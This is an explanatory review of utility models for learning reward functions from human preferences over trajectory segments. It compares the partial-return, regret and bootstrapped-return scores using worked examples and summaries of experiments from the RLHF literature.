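# Utility models for learning reward functions from human preferences over trajectories

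## Learning a reward function from choices between trajectories

Preference-based reward learning gives an AI system a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. People watch pairs of short recordings of the system's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. An algorithm then searches for a reward function (a rule that scores each step of behaviour) that would explain those choices, and the system trains to maximise the learned reward. The method is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers also use to tune chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behaviour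 for which it is far from clear how to write a reward by hand.

To infer rewards from people's choices, the algorithm needs an assumption about how someone who wants certain things would choose between two trajectories. This assumption is a utility model, which many papers call a preference model. For years, nearly everyone assumed that people tend to prefer the trajectory with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this was a mistake, and proposed a different model. Researchers have since proposed a third.

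### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. The environment is in some state s, such as the position of every joint of a robot. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step. Transitions are deterministic if each action in each state has only one possible result, and stochastic otherwise. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state.

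The return is the total reward over a run. Many treatments discount it, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Knox and colleagues mostly set γ to 1, which removes discounting, in tasks with terminal states, after which every reward is 0. They are wary of building a discount into the learning step because psychologists and economists have found that people do not generally discount at a constant exponential rate. Christiano and colleagues also leave out discounting, and note that this treats the person as indifferent to when things happen within a recording.

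Much of the disagreement between the utility models turns on how good a situation is, as opposed to how much reward it pays right now. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definitions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward if the agent follows the policy. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action once and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the Q-value minus the value, so it measures the gain or loss from that single departure. An asterisk marks the versions that belong to an optimal policy, one that does at least as well as any other from every state:

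V*(s) = the expected return from s under an optimal policy

Q*(s, a) = the expected value of r(s, a, s′) + V*(s′)

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

A* never rises above zero, since no action beats the best one. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

These quantities are easy to check in a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. The agent moves one cell left or right at a time, each move earns a reward of −1, and the run ends when the agent reaches the goal in cell 5. Moves are deterministic and rewards are not discounted. The best policy is to walk right, which takes 5 − i moves from cell i, so V*(i) = −(5 − i), which is −5 in cell 0, −1 in cell 4 and 0 at the goal. From cell 4, a step right earns −1 and ends the run, so its Q-value is −1, the same as V*(4), and its advantage is 0. A step left earns −1 and puts the agent in cell 3, where V*(3) = −2, so its Q-value is −3 and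 its advantage is −2. The agent loses one point for the wasted move and one for the move that undoes it.

### Segments and labels

A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, recorded as states and actions without rewards. A segment with k actions contains k + 1 states because it includes the final state. Christiano and colleagues showed people segments as video clips of one to two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds on average. Earlier researchers had asked people to judge whole trajectories. Short clips required roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as whole trajectories did, but less than ten times as much human time.

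Each answer becomes a label, a pair of numbers μ1 and μ2 that add up to 1. The label is (1, 0) if the person prefers the first segment, (0, 1) if they prefer the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that people said they could not compare.

Their system could not reset the environment to a state of their choosing, so the two clips in a pair generally began in different places, which, as they noted, complicates the interpretation of the comparisons. In the corridor, suppose segment L starts in cell 3 and moves to 2 and then 1, while segment R starts in cell 1 and moves to 2 and then 3. Both consist of two moves and pass through the same three cells, but L begins closer to the goal and R ends closer to it. Which segment counts as better behaviour depends on the utility model.

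### Fitting the reward

Fitting starts from a score, a formula that takes a segment and a candidate reward function and returns a number. The difference between two segments' scores then goes through the logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability:

P(first preferred) = logistic(score of first − score of second)

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, a lead of 2 about 0.88 and a lead of 4 about 0.98.

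The algorithm compares these predictions with the labels by means of the cross-entropy loss, summed over every labelled pair:

loss = −Σ [μ1 log P(first preferred) + μ2 log P(second preferred)]

Minimising this loss finds the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely. Suppose the current candidate scores the first segment 2 higher than the second. The pair then adds 0.13 to the loss if the person chose the first segment, 2.13 if they chose the second, and 1.13 if they called it a tie. The loss from a tie is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal.

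The reward function is usually a neural network, and gradient descent adjusts its parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is P − μ1, the predicted probability minus the label. A choice that the current reward already predicts with confidence therefore barely changes the parameters, while a surprising choice changes them much more.

Christiano and colleagues ran this fitting while the agent was training. The agent acted to maximise the current learned reward, people compared clips of its behaviour, and the new labels went into the next round of fitting. The system trained several reward networks and showed people the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions varied most. The researchers called this selection method crude, and it made performance worse in some tasks. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), on self-driving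 cars, still uses the same basic approach to fitting. It has annotators pick the more ethically appropriate of two simulated drives, then sums a learned reward along each, passes the difference through the logistic function and minimises the same loss.

The loss does not determine what the score should be. Knox and colleagues explicitly state that all the algorithms in the body of their paper minimise the same loss and differ only in how they compute the probability of a preference.

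### Where the choice rule comes from

A utility model combines a claim about what people look at in a segment (the score) with a claim about how reliably their choices follow that score (the choice rule). The choice rule here is the logistic formula, also called Boltzmann, Bradley-Terry, logit, softmax, or Luce-Shepard. In its softmax form, the probability of choosing the first segment is e^(score 1) divided by e^(score 1) + e^(score 2). Dividing top and bottom by e^(score 1) gives the logistic function of score 1 − score 2.

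The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959 from an axiom about choice. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, state that under this axiom, the probability of picking an option from a large menu equals the probability of picking it from a smaller menu contained in the large one, times the probability that the choice from the large menu falls within the smaller one. People who obey the axiom choose as if each option had a positive weight and they picked in proportion to the weights. Using the logarithm of each weight as the option's score gives the softmax rule. The weights are determined only up to a common factor, so the scores are determined only up to an added constant, and only the differences between scores affect the choice probabilities.

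The axiom does not constrain choices between only two options. Pairwise choices can be tested against a companion condition, the product rule, which Luce and Patrick Suppes published in 1965. It implies that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If a person picks a over b 73% of the time and b over c 73% of the time, then under the rule that person must pick a over c about 88% of the time.

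Roger Shepard, in *Stimulus and response generalization* (1957), proposed that the probability of mistaking one stimulus for another falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them. In an older account, which L. L. Thurstone put forward in 1927, each option produces a noisy impression of its worth, and the person picks the option whose impression is stronger at that moment. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, recounts how theorists connected Thurstone's account to Luce's rule. For pairs, Thurstone's account with independent impressions matches Luce's rule exactly when the differences between the impressions follow a logistic distribution. Thurstone had assumed normally distributed noise, but Luce's table showed that the predictions for pairs are virtually identical, so the exact shape of the curve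 probably matters little over most of its range.

Under the plain logistic rule, the chance of a mistaken answer shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the comparison is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. They did not explain why they chose 10%.

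The rule can also include a temperature, a positive number that divides the score difference before the logistic function is applied. A high temperature moves every choice probability towards one half, and a low one means the better-scoring segment is chosen almost every time. Researchers usually fix the temperature at 1, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the probabilities as halving the temperature and doesn't change the optimal policies. However, Knox and colleagues mention that a separate temperature becomes useful if the loss contains terms besides the cross-entropy, since rescaling the reward may affect those terms.

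Reward learning can rely on much weaker assumptions about choice than the Boltzmann rule. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that with unlimited data it is enough for people to choose their preferred segment more than half the time, whatever the exact probabilities. The logistic form is useful mainly because it lets an algorithm learn from fewer comparisons and shorter segments. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised 2026), also check their results against a noiseless rule, under which people always choose the better-scoring segment.

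Researchers therefore largely agree on the choice rule but disagree about the score. The preference models that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare "differ solely in the segment statistic", which is their term for the score. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same logistic function as *The Ethical Decision Head* but applies it to a different quantity that includes reward the person only expects.

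### Three candidate scores

The partial return of a segment, which Christiano and colleagues popularized, is the sum of its rewards. Regret, which Knox and colleagues proposed, is the negated sum of the optimal advantages of the segment's actions, and people who judge by it prefer the segment with less regret. The bootstrapped return, from Marklund and Van Roy, is the partial return plus the person's estimate of the value of the segment's last state, which may be wrong.

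These scores reflect different assumptions about what a person takes into account. Someone who judges by partial return ignores whatever would happen after the clip ends. In chess, where only the final result counts, that leaves very little to judge. The scores also differ in how they treat luck. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win is a poor decision with an excellent outcome, and a person might reasonably judge by either. They also differ in how they treat mistaken beliefs. Suppose a viewer of the corridor wrongly thinks that a hidden passage leads from cell 1 straight to the goal. She may well pick L. An algorithm that assumes she is well informed could infer that she values being in cell 1 for its own sake, when she only wants the agent to reach the goal.

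Which score to use depends on whether the true reward can be recovered from choices based on it, and on whether people choose that way or could learn to. It also depends on how much harm a wrong assumption about this would do, because the algorithm will fit some reward function to the labels even if people choose differently.

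## The partial-return model, in which people add up the reward they see

The partial-return model scores a segment by the sum of its rewards. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

In the corridor every move earns a reward of −1, so segments L and R both score −2 and the model predicts that people will pick each half the time, even though the agent walks away from the goal in L and towards it in R. Almost every other pair of two-move segments is also tied. The exceptions are pairs in which just one segment steps from cell 4 into the goal on its first move. The run then ends, the second step earns 0, and the segment scores −1, so the model predicts that people will pick it over L or R 73% of the time. The only two-move segments that can teach this model about the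 goal are therefore those in which the agent reaches it on the first move.

### How summed reward became the standard

Early researchers differed in whether they scored behaviour by reward. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had an expert compare two short runs from the same starting state. They assumed the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the run closer to what that policy would have done. Their experts were computer programs with hand-designed target policies. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Fürnkranz et al. instead derived preferences from utilities observed for trajectories. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, whose basic approach Christiano and colleagues followed, assumed a reward linear in hand-coded features.

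Linear rewards remain common in robotics. The software library *APReL* (2021) computes the reward of a step as a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance to an obstacle. The reward of a trajectory then depends only on its accumulated features, and learning means finding a few weights. Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with a neural network, which let them work with dozens of joints or with raw Atari images.

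They also compared clips with different starting points. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) wrote in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that they knew of no algorithm that could handle such comparisons, because a person might prefer a trajectory for its starting situation rather than for what the agent did. The partial-return model avoids this problem by assuming that people value a good starting position only for the reward it leads to during the clip.

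### Clips, contractors and anticipated reward

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a built-in reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. For most tasks the raters were contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared clips for between 30 minutes and five hours. The researchers also used a synthetic rater, a program that always picked the clip with more true reward.

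With 700 labels per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. In Atari, 5,500 human labels produced substantial learning in most games, but the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each robot result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences between human and synthetic labels don't mean much.

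With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward was "slightly better shaped", meaning that it also gave credit for behaviour that high reward typically follows. Marklund and Van Roy cite this part of the paper as a sign that people choose partly on the reward they anticipate. But the 1,400 labels came from the program, which added up only the true reward within each clip, so any credit for later reward must have come from the fitting. A plausible explanation is that the labels constrain only the total for a clip, so the network can move some of the credit to earlier steps.

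The human labels are better evidence, though there is less of it. On Ant, a walking robot, human labels clearly beat synthetic ones, apparently because the researchers had asked raters to prefer robots that stood upright. This result is therefore weak evidence about what people do unprompted. Enduro is a driving game in which the agent has to pass other cars, and random exploration rarely gets it past one. The raters seem to have looked ahead, as they tended to reward any progress towards passing, and this helped the agent outperform one that the same algorithm had trained on the game's own score.

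### The case for adding up

Partial return takes little computation. To score a segment under a candidate reward function, an algorithm evaluates the function once per step and adds up the results, without needing transition probabilities or optimal values (V*). A score that contains V* takes much more computation, because V* depends on the reward function, which changes with every step of gradient descent. With partial return, as *SENIOR* (2025) notes, reward learning becomes binary classification, a routine machine learning problem.

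Under this model, the rater also needs to know little about how to do the task. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argue for learning what to achieve separately from how to achieve it. They assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Someone who watches a game of Go can see who won without knowing which moves won it. Working out which moves mattered is the credit assignment problem, which reward modelling leaves to the agent. If people give demonstrations or feedback about advantages instead, they have to solve that problem themselves, so they must know roughly how to play optimally. Agents trained that way typically don't end up far better than people.

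This argument supports reward models in general, including those fitted with scores other than partial return. But it supports partial return in particular, because a person who judges segments by regret needs to know which actions were good.

A learned reward may also remain valid when the environment changes. Suppose someone actually opens a passage from cell 1 of the corridor to the goal. Each move still has a reward of −1, so the old reward function is still correct, and an agent that plans with it will find the new route. The advantages, however, do change. Stepping left from cell 2 had an advantage of −2 before the passage opened. Afterwards it is an optimal action, with an advantage of 0, and stepping right is now a mistake.

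Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give this intuition a mathematical basis in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They prove that if people compare segments by return under the Boltzmann rule, unlimited comparisons of all possible segments determine the reward of every possible transition. These include comparisons between a single transition with reward r and an empty segment, whose return is 0. People prefer the transition with probability logistic(r), so r can be calculated from that probability. If r is −1, for example, they prefer the transition 27% of the time.

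They also prove that data computed from Q-values do not have this guarantee. Such data determine only an action's average reward over its possible next states, so the learned reward can be badly wrong if the probabilities of those states change. This result also covers choices based on regret, because optimal advantages are computed from Q-values. The favourable theorem for partial return, however, assumes infinite data, exactly Boltzmann noise, and comparisons between a clip and nothing, which raters never see. When raters compare ordinary clips of equal length, the reward may not be recovered.

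Reusing rewards has some experimental support. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) learned reward functions that could still train policies after the environment's dynamics had changed significantly, though they learned them from demonstrations rather than from preferences.

All of this depends on raters judging each clip by the reward in it. If they look ahead, as the Enduro raters apparently did, their expectations about how the game works become part of the learned reward. That may speed up training in the same game, but those expectations may be false if the game changes.

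### What the sum takes for granted

Adding up rewards ignores their order, so a drive that starts badly and ends well scores the same as one with the same rewards in reverse. The model also assumes that people trade off steps against each other at fixed rates, though this is less restrictive than it sounds. In Reacher, where a robot arm has to stay close to a target, Christiano and colleagues told raters that being near for a while and far for a while was worse than staying at a middling distance. A sum can express this if the penalty is the square of the distance. Distances of 0 and 2 then give a total penalty of 4, while distances of 1 and 1 give 2.

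Their instructions for Hopper, a one-legged robot, fit the partial-return model less well. Raters were to look first at movement to the right and to use height only as a tiebreaker. A sum can approximate this with a small weight on height, but a large enough gain in height will then outweigh a small loss of forward movement.

The reward of a step must also depend only on that step. Wirth and colleagues warn that a person's real criterion may depend on more than that, in which case no such reward function can reproduce it. Letting the reward depend on earlier steps partly solves this. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues gave the reward network the last four frames instead of one, and they mention that a recurrent network could take in the whole history.

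Raters can only add up the reward they can see. The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalise large torques (turning forces at the joints), which are invisible in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty.

Finally, nothing before or after the segment counts. The Atari instructions followed this rule closely. Raters were not to care how the agent got into its situation, or whether it had more lives or had reached a higher level. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they could treat the clip as average play, but a clip that showed it dying was definitely bad.

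### The car and the wall

Knox and colleagues object that people care a great deal about what happens after a clip ends. They describe two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash badly into the wall, but the clip ends before the impact, with a total reward of 0. In the second, the car begins on the verge of a crash and escapes with a scrape, which loses it some reward. The partial-return model favours the first clip. If the scrape loses 2 points, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 88% of the time.

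Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers will prefer the car that escapes. I expect nearly everyone to agree, but the example relies on intuition and partly on where the clip stops.

One more second of footage would show the crash, and the summed reward would then rank the clips correctly. But longer clips take longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues found that they were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, and chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew roughly in proportion to clip length.

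A defender of partial return can reply that raters should be asked a different question, as Christiano and colleagues did when they told raters, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." A rater who follows that instruction picks the car heading for the wall. This seemingly perverse choice does no harm if other clips show actual crashes. The algorithm then learns that crashes are very bad and scrapes slightly bad, and the agent learns from experience that speeding towards a wall ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues partly agree. They suspect that people can judge either the quality of decisions or the desirability of outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they do.

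The reply is coherent, but it depends on raters ignoring what they expect to happen next, and the Enduro raters apparently didn't, even though their instructions included the same kind of warning. Two earlier studies of human advice also give some reason for caution. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues report that feedback about immediate reward was hard to use in these studies and that feedback about long-term return worked better. The advice was on individual actions, and their explanation is that short-term preferences in one state can't be traded off against those in another. Clips of several steps reduce that problem, because a single comparison can weigh a gain at one moment against a loss at another.

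### Who still assumes it

Partial return remains the default. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) write in *SP3O* that most of the literature assumes it and that it has been successful in practice. Much of the recent work that uses it addresses other problems, such as choosing informative comparisons and guiding exploration (*SENIOR*) or planning when comparisons are scarce (*UBP2*, 2026). *PrefMoE* (2026), which combines several reward networks, adopts the summed score "following prior work". It makes sense to keep the usual score when testing a new way of selecting queries, since changing both would make the results harder to interpret.

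The partial-return model is also convenient because its score is built from per-step rewards, which fit easily into the usual procedure for learning from a fixed dataset. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes that procedure as fitting a reward to the comparisons, using it to label every transition in the data, and running an off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm on the labeled data.

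*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream models. It also notes that fitting a summed reward to regret-based choices can still lead to an equivalent optimal policy, so wrongly assuming partial return may do less harm than it seems.

Assmus and colleagues themselves abandon the partial-return model. Their score adds an estimate of how well the policy shown will do after the segment ends. In their example, which is much like L and R, one segment moves towards a goal and another moves away from it. Both have the same average distance from the goal, but an evaluator would prefer the first.

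## The regret model, in which people judge how good the decisions were

Two segments can earn the same reward even though the agent acts well in one and badly in the other. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare segments by how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. A chess player reviewing a finished game does something similar when she asks how much worse each move was than the best move she could have made.

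### From one step to a whole segment

Suppose for now that transitions are deterministic. Before a step, the most the agent can still earn is V* of its current state. After the step it has received a reward r, and the most it can still earn is V* of the new state. The regret of the step is the amount lost in between:

regret of a step = V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)]

The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. For two steps that lead from s0 through s1 to s2, with rewards r0 and r1, the sum is

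[V*(s0) − r0 − V*(s1)] + [V*(s1) − r1 − V*(s2)] = V*(s0) − (r0 + r1 + V*(s2))

V*(s1) appears once with a minus sign, because the first step ends there, and once with a plus sign, because the second step starts there. The two terms cancel. In a longer segment every intermediate value cancels in the same way, which leaves

regret = V*(first state) − (partial return + V*(last state))

The formula still contains the partial return. It also includes how much reward the agent could have earned from where the clip began and how much it can still earn from where the clip ends.

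In the corridor, segment L starts in cell 3 (V* = −2), earns −2 and ends in cell 1 (V* = −4). Its regret is −2 − (−2 − 4) = 4, or 2 points for each move in the wrong direction. Segment R starts in cell 1, earns −2 and ends in cell 3, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. Because lower regret is better, the model reverses the sign of the regret before applying the logistic function, which gives scores of −4 for L and 0 for R. It predicts that people will choose R with probability logistic(4), about 0.98, whereas the partial return model predicts an even split.

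*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the model with a pair of grid-world clips that have exactly these scores. Knox showed a similar pair in a short talk, *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* (2023), and said that people strongly tend to prefer the optimal clip.

Under this model, clips from anywhere in the corridor can provide information about the goal. Each move left adds 2 to the regret and each move right adds nothing, so a two-move segment has a regret of 0, 2 or 4 even if the agent never gets near cell 5. Under partial return, only clips that reached the goal on the first move were informative.

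The two models predict the same preferences when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run until the task ends. V* of the first state is then the same for both segments and V* of the last state is 0, so only the difference in partial return remains. Their predictions differ for segments that start in different states or stop before the task ends, which describes most of the segments that raters see.

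### Taking out the luck

With random transitions, the formula above can assign a bad decision less regret than a good one. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 points and has a 1% chance of paying 100. A buyer loses 1 point on average, so the best decision is not to buy, and V* beforehand is 0. A buyer who wins nets 98 points, so the formula gives her a regret of 0 − 98 = −98, which is better than the regret of 0 for someone who didn't buy.

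Knox and colleagues correct this by measuring the luck in each step. Luck is the difference between how well the step turned out and how well the action turns out on average:

luck = [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s, a)

Adding this to the regret of the step cancels everything that depends on the actual outcome:

V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)] + [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a) = −A*(s, a)

The regret of a segment is then the negated sum of the optimal advantages of its actions. The winning buyer had 99 points of good luck, so her regret is −98 + 99 = 1. A losing buyer has 2 points of regret before the correction and 1 point of bad luck, so her regret is 2 − 1 = 1. The person who didn't buy still has a regret of 0. With the correction, a segment has zero regret if it is optimal and positive regret otherwise, regardless of luck.

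The corrected model predicts that, 73% of the time, people will prefer the clip of someone declining the ticket to the clip of someone winning with it, which is a strong claim about people. Knox and colleagues remark that the uncorrected formula seems to fit people who judge by outcomes instead, since it does not remove the effect of luck.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues now treat the uncorrected formula as a separate model. With its sign reversed, the formula gives the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus V* of the last state minus V* of the first. In their example, a delivery vehicle can enter a tunnel and come out of another one chosen at random. If it comes out at the exit where there is a sheep, it loses 50 points and the run ends. People who judge by the change in expected return would prefer the vehicle that ends up best off, while people who judge by regret would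 prefer the one that made the best decisions. The human choices that Knox and colleagues collected in 2022 cannot be used to tell the two models apart, because transitions in that task were deterministic.

### What regret means elsewhere

Researchers in online learning, who study algorithms that learn while they act, use "regret" for a different quantity. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) defines it, in the simplest case, as the reward that the best single action would have earned over all rounds so far, minus the reward the learner earned. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero over time. This kind of regret compares the learner's whole history with a single action chosen in hindsight. Knox and colleagues instead compare each step in a short clip with the best action in the state the agent had reached, so a mistake made before the clip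 began doesn't count.

In the economic theory of choice, regret is the disappointment people expect to feel if the option they rejected would have turned out better, and they choose partly to avoid it. Someone who declines a lottery ticket and then sees her number come up feels this kind of regret, but she has no regret as Knox and colleagues define it, because declining was the right decision.

### The dog trainers

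The idea that people react to the quality of a decision is older than the regret model. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) studied people who train an agent by praising or scolding it after each action. Earlier researchers had found that agents that treat praise as reward often fall into loops of actions that keep earning praise. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that trainers' feedback reflected whether the agent was doing better or worse than usual.

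The researchers recruited people online to teach a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. In the first two runs, a bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. In the third run, every dog took the roundabout route. After each step, participants set a slider that ranged from punishment (scolding and a mild electric shock) to praise and treats, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50.

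The first step of the third run was the same for everyone, but trainers of bad dogs gave it an average of 9.8, trainers of alright dogs −18.3 and trainers of good dogs −10.8. The bad-dog group's average differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles the advantage function of the learner's current policy. This would explain why trainers praise an action less as the agent masters it, since an action the agent always takes has an advantage of zero over its usual behaviour. It would also explain why a mediocre action can earn praise early on and criticism later. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's feedback in the policy update where an estimate of the advantage would normally go. The researchers used it to teach a physical robot five behaviours.

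*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses the same substitution with feedback of −1, 0 or 1. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) also builds on it, and proves that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback equals the current policy's advantage.

Knox and colleagues instead use the best policy as the baseline, whatever the agent usually does. Their advantage, A*, can therefore never be positive, and the dog's roundabout step would get the same negative value in all three groups. The praise for the bad dogs is evidence against this baseline, at least for ratings of single steps. But the current-policy baseline doesn't fit the experiment perfectly either. An alright dog on its usual route has an advantage of zero over its current policy, yet its trainers marked it down by 18 points, as if they were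 comparing its route with the shorter path. People may well use both baselines.

The choice of baseline probably matters less when people compare clips than when they rate single steps. If two clips each show one action from the same state, the state's value cancels whichever policy is used to compute it, but the actions' Q-values still depend on that policy. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, a more recent regret-based method, accounts for the policy that produced each trajectory, on the grounds that existing methods often wrongly assume the trajectories came from an optimal policy.

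### Fitting a reward when V* keeps moving

COACH needs no reward function, but Knox and colleagues want to learn one. Calculating regret then takes a lot of computation, because V* and Q* change whenever the candidate reward function does. In their delivery task, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 points on brick. If the estimated penalty for brick falls from 2 points to 1, driving around it no longer helps, and the values of many cells change. The algorithm would have to solve the whole task again after every update to score the segments exactly.

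Knox and colleagues avoid this with successor features, a technique from André Barreto and colleagues. It requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the vehicle has moved onto brick or collected a coin. A policy's successor features are the expected total of each feature when following the policy from a given state onward. They depend on where the policy leads and not on the weights, so the algorithm only has to compute them once. The policy's value under any candidate reward is then a weighted sum of its successor features.

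Suppose we use two features in the corridor, the number of moves and whether the agent reaches the goal. From cell 1, the policy "walk right" makes 4 moves and reaches the goal once. If each move is worth −1 and reaching the goal is worth 10, the policy's value is −4 + 10 = 6. If each move is worth 1 instead, the value is 4 + 10 = 14, and we don't have to work out again where the agent goes.

A second policy, "pace back and forth", never reaches the goal and makes infinitely many moves. Knox and colleagues handle such policies with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, which makes the discounted total about 1,000 moves. Pacing is then worth −1,000 under the first set of weights and 1,000 under the second. The algorithm estimates V* as the highest value among its stock of policies, which is 6 from walking right under the first set and 1,000 from pacing under the second.

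The full procedure has four steps:

1. Build a stock of policies. The researchers drew random reward functions, with each weight taken from a list of nine values between −50 and 50, and solved the task for each one. They kept every policy that was new and stopped after 300 repeats in a row. They then threw out any policy that was also optimal for the true reward, since real users would not have it. For the delivery task on which they collected human choices, this left solutions to 70 reward functions.
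2. Compute the successor features of every policy in the stock.
3. For the current candidate weights, estimate V* and Q* from the best policy in the stock, and use them to calculate the regret of each segment and the probability of each choice.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, and return to step 3.

Gradient descent needs a smooth function, so in step 3 the researchers replace the maximum with an average weighted heavily towards the highest value.

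The accuracy of the estimates depends on the policies in the stock. The best value in the stock cannot exceed V*, because no policy beats the optimal one, but it may fall well below V* if none of the policies suits the candidate reward. Knox and colleagues suggest using a varied stock and adding policies learned from demonstrations or from the current reward estimate as training goes on. They also report that the procedure runs more slowly than learning from partial return and that its loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so they kept the weights from the point where the loss was lowest.

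They were nonetheless optimistic that the method would scale. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, also began with algorithms that had to solve the task repeatedly, and researchers have made great progress on that problem. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which Knox co-wrote, was more critical, calling the existing regret-based algorithms brittle because they depend on a changing reward function, assume a simple form for it, and had been tried only in simplistic grid worlds.

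### One hundred grid worlds

Knox and colleagues tested how well each model learns when its assumption about people is true. They randomly generated 100 versions of the delivery task, on grids 3 to 15 cells wide and 5 to 10 high. Each grid had one success cell and varying numbers of failure cells and mildly good or bad cells. Transitions were deterministic. Each segment began in a random state and consisted of three random actions.

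A program that knew the true reward labelled the pairs. It labelled them once by partial return and once by regret, and each model then learned from the labels that matched its own assumption. The researchers repeated this with noiseless labels and with labels drawn from the Boltzmann rule, using training sets of 3 to 3,000 pairs. Finally they computed the best policy for each learned reward and measured how well it did on the true one. On their scale a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, and they counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. The number of worlds in which each model got there was as follows:

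| Labelled pairs | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

With only three pairs, the difference in average return could easily be chance (p = 0.12 without noise and 0.54 with it). With every larger number of pairs, it was significant at the 5% level, both with and without noise. The regret model's lead is consistent but not enormous, and the partial return model also solves most of the worlds when given enough labels.

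Longer clips narrowed the gap. In a separate test on 30 worlds with noiseless labels, the regret model did better than partial return with clips of up to six steps, but at 20 steps the two were about equal and partial return was sometimes slightly ahead. This roughly matches the formulas, in which the two scores converge as clips approach complete runs.

The gap between the two models widened when outcomes depended on chance. Knox and colleagues built small worlds in which some cells trigger a gamble with even odds, and trained the models on 3,000 pairs. The regret model was near-optimal in all ten worlds for each of four payoffs. When the gamble either won 1,000 points or lost 50, the partial return model failed in all ten. Noiseless labels based on partial return rank a win above a safe 50 points and a loss below it, which isn't enough to determine whether the gamble is worth taking.

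These results show how much a learner can infer from the labels, but they don't test whether real people would give such labels. They also depend partly on the rater's knowledge. A program that labels by regret has already solved the task, so each label contains some information about the solution, while a program that labels by partial return only has to add up three rewards. The regret-based learner is also given a set of policies computed with full knowledge of how the environment works. The partial-return learner doesn't need these policies to fit its reward. The comparison is a fair test of how many labels each model needs, but the two kinds of labels require very different amounts of knowledge to produce.

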